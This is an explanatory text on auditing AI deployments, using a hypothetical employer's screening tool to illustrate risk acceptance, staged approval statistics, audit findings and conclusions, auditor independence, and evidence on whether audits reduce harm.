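Sometimes the auditor and management agree on the size of the risk but not on whether to accept it. Standard 11.5 of the IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards covers this situation. If the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, concludes that management has accepted a risk above the organisation's appetite or tolerance, they must discuss it with senior management. If that doesn't resolve the matter, they must take it to the board. It isn't their job to resolve the risk, because an auditor who ordered the tool to be switched off would be making a management decision that they might later have to audit.

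The rule it replaced, the IIA's *Standard 2600*, used the same steps but applied them more loosely, when the level of risk "may be unacceptable to the organization". The newer wording is easier to apply when the board has set a number. At the invented employer, a best estimate of 675 against a limit of 600 is enough for the auditor to start the discussion. If the board has set no limits, the auditor has less to cite and should probably report their absence first.

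Both versions measure the risk against what the organisation is willing to accept. A board willing to accept enough wrong rejections would never trigger Standard 11.5, however badly applicants fared. Auditors need to report a breach of an obligation as a breach, even if it is within the organisation's tolerance. Standard 1.3, in the same set of standards, separately covers reporting legal and regulatory violations to people who can act on them.

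Setting a tolerance also achieves little if nothing happens when a risk exceeds it. The Australian Taxation Office, as mentioned earlier, had two AI-related risks above its tolerance, and its reviews of them were overdue. The Tax Office deserves some credit for rating its risks, because without ratings nobody could have seen that these two were above tolerance. But while a review is overdue, the organisation continues to carry a risk it has rated as too high, without anyone making a new decision to accept it.

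The national audit doesn't show whether either risk later came down. In a similar case, an auditor could ask for the date each risk first exceeded the limit and for every decision since then to continue. If there are no such decisions, people have got used to the risk without anyone accepting it.

### What a valid acceptance record contains

An acceptance record should let a stranger work out what someone agreed to and when the agreement ends. For the invented employer it might contain the following:

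| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | About 675 wrong rejections a year (range 380 to 1,120), more than half of them in group B |
| Owner | The HR director manages the risk; the board accepts it, because it is above the limit of 600 |
| Evidence | The blind re-screening and the seeded-error test, with dates, the tool's version and the cut-off score |
| Conditions | Recruiters get a simpler reversal form within two weeks, and a second review starts within two months |
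| Expiry | Six months after signature; without a new decision, the employer stops rejecting people on the tool's recommendation |
| Triggers for an earlier decision | A vendor update, a new cut-off score, more than 7% of recommended rejections wrong, or a catch rate below 50% |

The owner needs to be a named person or body with the authority to spend money on the problem or stop the deployment. A head of recruitment who can do neither would take the blame for the risk without being able to act on it. Converting the rate into a number of people for the period covered also helps. If nothing improved, the board would be accepting about 340 wrong rejections in six months, and it is less likely to approve that figure without scrutiny than a rating of "residual risk: medium".

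The conditions attached to an acceptance are the easiest part to forget, because the deployment can continue even if nobody meets them. The unfinished security checks on the ATO's model-building platform show why a condition needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The acceptance also needs an expiry date. Without one, a decision to tolerate a problem during a busy summer can still be in force three years later, after the person who made it has left.

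The record should leave out anything that the signatory has no power to accept. The board can accept that some wrong rejections will occur while it improves the review, but it can't accept unlawful discrimination on behalf of the people who would suffer it. If those people sued, writing "legal risk accepted" beside the impact ratio would mainly give them evidence.

A good record also protects honest decision-makers. After something goes wrong, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to treat the bad outcome as proof of a bad decision. To counter this, courts in many countries judge company directors on whether they acted in good faith and on enough information, rather than on how their decision turned out. Auditors could judge risk acceptance in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because shareholders chose to invest in the company and its management, while a rejected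 applicant had no such choice. Good faith may be a reason not to punish the director, but the employer still has to remedy the harm to the applicant.

### Accepting risk in stages

For a new system, there may not be enough evidence to accept the full risk at once. One option is to accept it in stages. Suppose a health regulator lets a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits how much harm a mistake can do. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

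The numbers show what each stage could establish. Suppose the physicians find no serious error. As with the sample of recruiters' reviews, solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n* patients gives the highest error rate *r* that a clean result leaves plausible:

| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
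| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

A perfect record over 500 patients would therefore still be compatible with about one serious error in every 170. That error rate may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be alarming for a blood thinner. Gasiola and colleagues warn that someone who treats a harm as having zero probability because it hasn't yet appeared in the data has a reason to collect less data.

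The 0.6% limit also depends on the physicians noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%. If the company updated the AI after the 300th patient, only 200 cases would apply to the new version, and its limit would be about 1.5%.

For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. From patient 101, the review can only find mistakes that have already reached someone, so whoever approves that step is assuming that any harm will be minor or reversible. After patient 500, detection also slows down. If the serious error rate rose to 2%, a weekly sample of 20 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including a serious error.

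The employer could use similar stages after each vendor update. About 5% of the tool's recommended rejections are normally wrong, so requiring no errors would block nearly every update. Suppose the employer holds all rejections from the new version while experienced recruiters spend ten minutes reviewing each of the first 100, and approves the version if fewer than ten are wrong. A tool with the normal error rate would pass about 97% of the time, but one with double that rate would still pass 45% of the time. If recruiters reviewed 500 recommended rejections and allowed at most 35 errors, the normal tool would pass about 98% of the time and the worse one only about 1%. That stage would take about 83 hours of recruiters' time and cover a little over four days of recommended rejections.

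## Reporting the result and checking that faults are fixed

A board member at the hypothetical employer won't re-screen 400 applications to check the auditor's figures, so how the auditor writes the report largely determines what the board believes about the deployment and what it does next.

### The five parts of a finding

Auditors commonly write up a fault in five parts. For the employer's human review, the finding might read as follows:

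| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The board allows no more than 600 wrong rejections a year after review. The HR director approved the deployment on the assumption that recruiters catch 90% of the tool's wrong recommendations. |
| What the auditor found | Recruiters caught 22 of 40 planted errors (55%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 69%). They have about two minutes for a review that takes ten when done carefully. |
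| Cause | HR set the number of recruiters before anyone had timed a review, and nobody is responsible for comparing workload with staffing. Recruiters must write 100 words to reverse a rejection but can confirm one with a click. |
| Consequence | The employer wrongly rejects an estimated 675 qualified applicants a year (range 380 to 1,120), more than half of them in group B. The best estimate is above the board's limit, although the range extends below it. |
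| Recommendation | Simplify the reversal form within two weeks. Within two months, start a second review or change the cut-off score so that recruiters have fewer rejections to check. The auditor will then repeat the test. |

The cause is the easiest part to get wrong. If the auditor had written that recruiters were careless, the employer would probably have bought more training, and recruiters would still have had only two minutes for each review. The auditor can test whether lack of time is the cause by planting 40 new errors and allowing ten minutes for each review. If recruiters catch 33, lack of time is a convincing cause, because chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50. If they still catch about 22, they probably don't recognise the qualifications they are overlooking, and training would be the better remedy.

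The recommendation leaves management a choice of method, so that the auditor won't be checking their own design the following year.

### From findings to a conclusion

The wording of a conclusion depends on how much work supports it. An auditor giving reasonable assurance has done enough to make a positive statement, such as "the review control worked effectively during the year". With limited assurance, the auditor has done less and says only that nothing they saw suggests the control failed. An auditor who had read the employer's policy and interviewed two recruiters could honestly write that, even though recruiters miss 45% of the tool's errors. The report should therefore describe the work beside the conclusion.

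Financial auditors give an unqualified, or clean, conclusion when they have enough evidence and find no serious fault. Otherwise, their choice depends on the type of problem and how far it spreads, and the same scheme works for a deployment:

| Problem | Confined to one part | Affects the deployment as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a serious fault | Qualified: satisfactory except for that part | Adverse: the deployment doesn't meet the criteria |
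| The auditor can't get important evidence | Qualified: satisfactory except for what nobody could check | No conclusion |

The auditor should give an adverse conclusion on the human review control, because all 30,000 recommended rejections pass through it, it fails its design test, and its catch rate is far below the 90% that the director relied on. A qualified conclusion would be fair if the employer's only serious fault were the 30 unanswered requests for a second review. The auditor should also report that the evidence does not show whether the employer stayed within the limit of 600.

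If HR refuses to let the auditor see any of the recruiters' decisions, the auditor can't reach a conclusion on the deployment, however well the tool performs. Some employers might prefer this to an adverse conclusion, so they have a reason to withhold evidence. The auditor can reduce the temptation by naming whoever withheld the evidence and still reporting every fault found elsewhere.

Findings can also be more serious together than they seem separately. The employer's log had no sign-off for 1,200 recommended rejections. If nobody reviewed those applications, and 5% of the recommendations were wrong, all 60 errors got through. Recruiters would have missed another 648 of the remaining 1,440 errors, so the estimate of missed errors rises from 675 to 708. An auditor who rated the two findings separately could treat the missing sign-offs as untidy record-keeping and overlook their effect on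 the estimate.

### Why one overall score can mislead

Boards like scores, and a director who oversees 20 deployments needs some way to decide which report to read first. Suppose the auditor marks the employer out of 100 in five areas:

| Area | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 95 | 95 |
| Records | 90 | 90 |
| Vendor contracts | 85 | 95 |
| Incident response | 80 | 90 |
| Human review | 30 | 30 |
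| Average | 76 | 80 |

The average rises by four points, but no fewer applicants are wrongly rejected. Improving contracts may have been easier than hiring recruiters. In an average, strength in one area offsets weakness in another, but a well-drafted contract doesn't help a qualified person whose application was reviewed for two minutes. The Ontario purchasing agency's scoring of AI scribes had the same defect, because a bidder could lose every point for accuracy and still pass.

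Reporting the lowest mark beside the average would solve much of the problem. A director would see 30 both years and know where to look. The auditor should also keep missing evidence out of the marks, because a zero for "not tested" and a zero for "failed" need different responses.

### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs" and propose a standard report structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the invented employer, the details that keep the report accurate might be these:

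| Detail | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tool's version, prompt and cut-off score on the test dates | Applying the error rate to a later version |
| Period | Logs for the full year; planted errors over 20 working days in October | Assuming that the auditor measured the catch rate all year |
| Exclusions | How the vendor built the model; use of the scores for promotions | Reading silence as approval |
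| Assumptions | Planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones; nobody deliberately misled the auditor | Treating the estimates as firmer than they are |
| Events that end validity | A vendor update, a new cut-off score, new types of vacancy, a change in the number of recruiters | Relying on a conclusion about a deployment that no longer exists |

The report should say what event would make each finding out of date, because findings about governance usually stay valid longer than findings about the tool. If a vendor update invalidates the measured error rate and the vendor releases nine updates a year, that finding will last about six weeks on average. Someone also has to watch for these events and mark the out-of-date findings in the published copy.

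Regular retesting is an alternative. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new product from the AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with a certification based on quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells similar assessments. Quarterly tests are clearly better than annual ones, but the employer's tool is updated nine times a year, so most versions would be replaced without being tested.

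If every finding expired automatically after an update, the employer could get rid of an adverse conclusion by asking the vendor for a trivial change. It is safer to let assurance lapse after an update but keep faults open until a retest shows that they are fixed.

Brundage and colleagues allow summarised or redacted versions for outsiders, while the full report goes to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. This protects trade secrets and security details. But whoever writes the summary can leave out the worst finding, so the auditor should write or at least approve it. The summary should also state the same conclusion and expiry events as the full report.

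### Threats to independence

The employer picks its auditor, pays the fee and sees the draft first. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to soften a finding. The employer's choice of auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms each have a 20% chance, independently of one another, of judging the employer's review control adequate. If the employer can learn all five firms' likely judgements before hiring one, the chance that at least one would judge the control adequate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

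To prevent this kind of shopping, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry in either direction. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke the accreditation of firms that do poor work. These proposals are for frontier developers, and no single employer could set up such a body. An employer can still have a board committee, instead of HR, choose and pay the auditor, and limit the appointment to a single fixed term.

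An auditor that also sells advice has another conflict of interest. If it designed the employer's review procedure, it would have to criticise its own work to report that recruiters have too little time for reviews. ISO's rules forbid certifiers from advising clients on management systems, but an ordinary audit contract may not include this ban, so the employer would have to add it.

Auditors make mistakes, so it is hard to forbid companies from requesting edits to a report. Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. If HR produces timesheets showing that recruiters had 1,100 hours for reviews, not 1,000, the auditor should change the average time per review from two minutes to 2.2. The auditor should refuse a request from HR to replace "adverse" with "needs improvement". Keeping the draft,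 the requested changes and the auditor's replies lets a later reviewer see whether an edit corrected a fact or changed a conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with one such model in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their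 emissions. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the payment model alone contributed.

### In-house, shared or outsourced audit

An organisation that wants an internal audit also has to decide who will do it. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements for frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Case for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Fewer outsiders see sensitive information | More doubts about independence |
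| Shared: an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists | Access can vary with the task, and outsiders add credibility | Outsiders may still doubt its independence more than that of a fully outsourced audit |
| Fully outsourced | Fewest doubts about independence | Sensitive information leaves the organisation's direct control |

They favour the shared arrangement, which would also suit the invented employer. An internal lead who knows the applicant database could draw the samples, while outside recruiters re-screen the applications and a statistician plans the tests. The lead should report to the board, because one who reports to the HR director would be little more independent than HR itself. If the employer has no internal auditors, outsourcing is more realistic than building a department for one tool. Outsourcing also carries less security risk here than at a company guarding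 a frontier model.

Internal audit is a weaker safeguard without outside scrutiny. Risk managers in American banking warn that the authorities are replacing supervisors with internal auditors and that this could compromise independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). An internal auditor who knows that a supervisor may repeat the work can more easily resist a manager's request for a milder report.

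### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Frontier developers have now promised to bring in outsiders. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes its call for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the layers:

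1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

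For the third layer, a model evaluation isn't enough, and the outsider has to carry out an operating test, in the sense used for the employer. Testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack doesn't show whether the company's monitoring would detect someone trying to use it for one.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open putting the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

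Desai objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another working auditor, makes a similar case and adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the Accord's omissions matter because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and call the result independent.

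Deployers have no duties under the Accord. The hypothetical employer could still ask its vendor which company developed the underlying model, whether an outsider has assessed that company's controls, and what the assessment left out.

### Checking that faults are fixed

A second review is estimated to cut the hypothetical employer's wrong rejections from 675 to 398 a year, so the employer wrongly rejects about 23 more qualified applicants for each month it goes without one. Because of such harm, the auditor follows up the most harmful findings first and doesn't wait for the next annual audit.

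Suppose the HR director reports on time that the second review has started. The log confirms this, with two sign-offs for each rejection, but it doesn't show how many errors the two reviews catch together. The auditor therefore sends 80 new planted errors through both reviews, two each working day. Together, the reviews must catch at least 60% of them to meet the board's limit.

| Caught by the two reviews | Catch rate | 95% interval | What the auditor can report |
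|---|---|---|---|
| 59 of 80 | 74% | 63% to 82% | The fix works, if the tool still makes about 1,500 errors a year |
| 51 of 80 | 64% | 53% to 73% | The employer introduced a second review but hasn't shown that it is enough |

The auditor shouldn't reuse the original 40 errors, because recruiters may remember them. The new errors have to be about as hard to spot as the originals.

The employer might offer its own retest instead. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. Checking the employer's retest is cheaper and may be enough for a minor fault. The auditor should plant the errors itself if the fault caused serious harm or the person running the employer's retest is also responsible for the fix.

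New York City is an example of slow progress after an audit. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller audited how city agencies had governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. Agencies had to report some types of AI use each year, but the Comptroller found no rules or guidance on how they used it. The recommendations included adopting a unified framework and identifying and filling gaps in policy. In a follow-up on 27 August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had implemented each of the three recommendations only partially, according to Smart Cities Dive.

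"Partially implemented" can describe a wide range of progress. City & State reports that the city had developed definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a risk-assessment process. The city hadn't finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use. The unfinished items bear more directly on how tools affect residents, so counting only completed tasks would give too favourable an impression.

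Agencies could also choose whether to have a risk assessment, and the city relied on them to report their own tools. An agency with a risky tool has a reason to avoid both. The city responded that its March 2026 report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may reflect better reporting, but it doesn't refute the Comptroller's finding that the city lacked a complete inventory.

The Comptroller did check back, but this kind of follow-up measures whether officials carried out the recommendations, not whether fewer residents were wrongly affected by AI tools afterwards.

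### Evidence that audits reduce harm

In the Gujarat experiment, plants with the reformed audits polluted less than those in a randomly chosen comparison group. This is good evidence that an audit can reduce harm when auditors have reason to tell the truth. But a pollution auditor takes a physical measurement and compares it with a fixed legal limit, and a regulator can act on the result. The employer's auditor has to estimate how many qualified people the employer rejected, and often there is no authority to act on that estimate.

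*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examines how companies responded to Gender Shades, an earlier audit of commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. Gender Shades had published results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades hadn't named, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

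Public pressure probably explains some of that improvement. The comparison is weaker than Gujarat's because the companies were not chosen at random, and the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. The companies also knew which test they had failed and could have tuned their software to it. The study measured the software's errors on a set of photographs, not how its use affected people.

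Recent proposals for auditing frontier developers rely more on argument and on experience in other industries. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, for instance, argues that outside reviews can make companies more likely to follow their own safety frameworks. That is plausible, but more compliance reduces harm only if the framework contains the right measures. The public audits of AI in Ontario, Australia and New York described earlier recorded weaknesses and officials' responses, but did not measure whether fewer people were harmed afterwards.

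A direct test is possible. Suppose a vendor has 40 customers like the invented employer, and researchers choose 20 by lottery for a full audit. They estimate wrong rejections at all 40 by blind re-screening, before the audits and a year later:

| Employers | Average wrong rejections before | A year later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 675 | 450 | 225 |
| Not audited | 675 | 550 | 125 |

Wrong rejections fell by 225 per audited employer, but they also fell by 125 per employer in the comparison group, which had no audits, perhaps because the vendor improved the tool. The better estimate is therefore that each audit prevented 100 wrong rejections. Looking only at the audited employers would put the figure at 225. If each audit cost $60,000, that would be $600 for each wrong rejection avoided in the first year, compared with $144 for the second review. The second review looks like the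 better purchase, but the employer had no reason to buy it until someone tested the recruiters, because it believed they were catching 90% of the errors.
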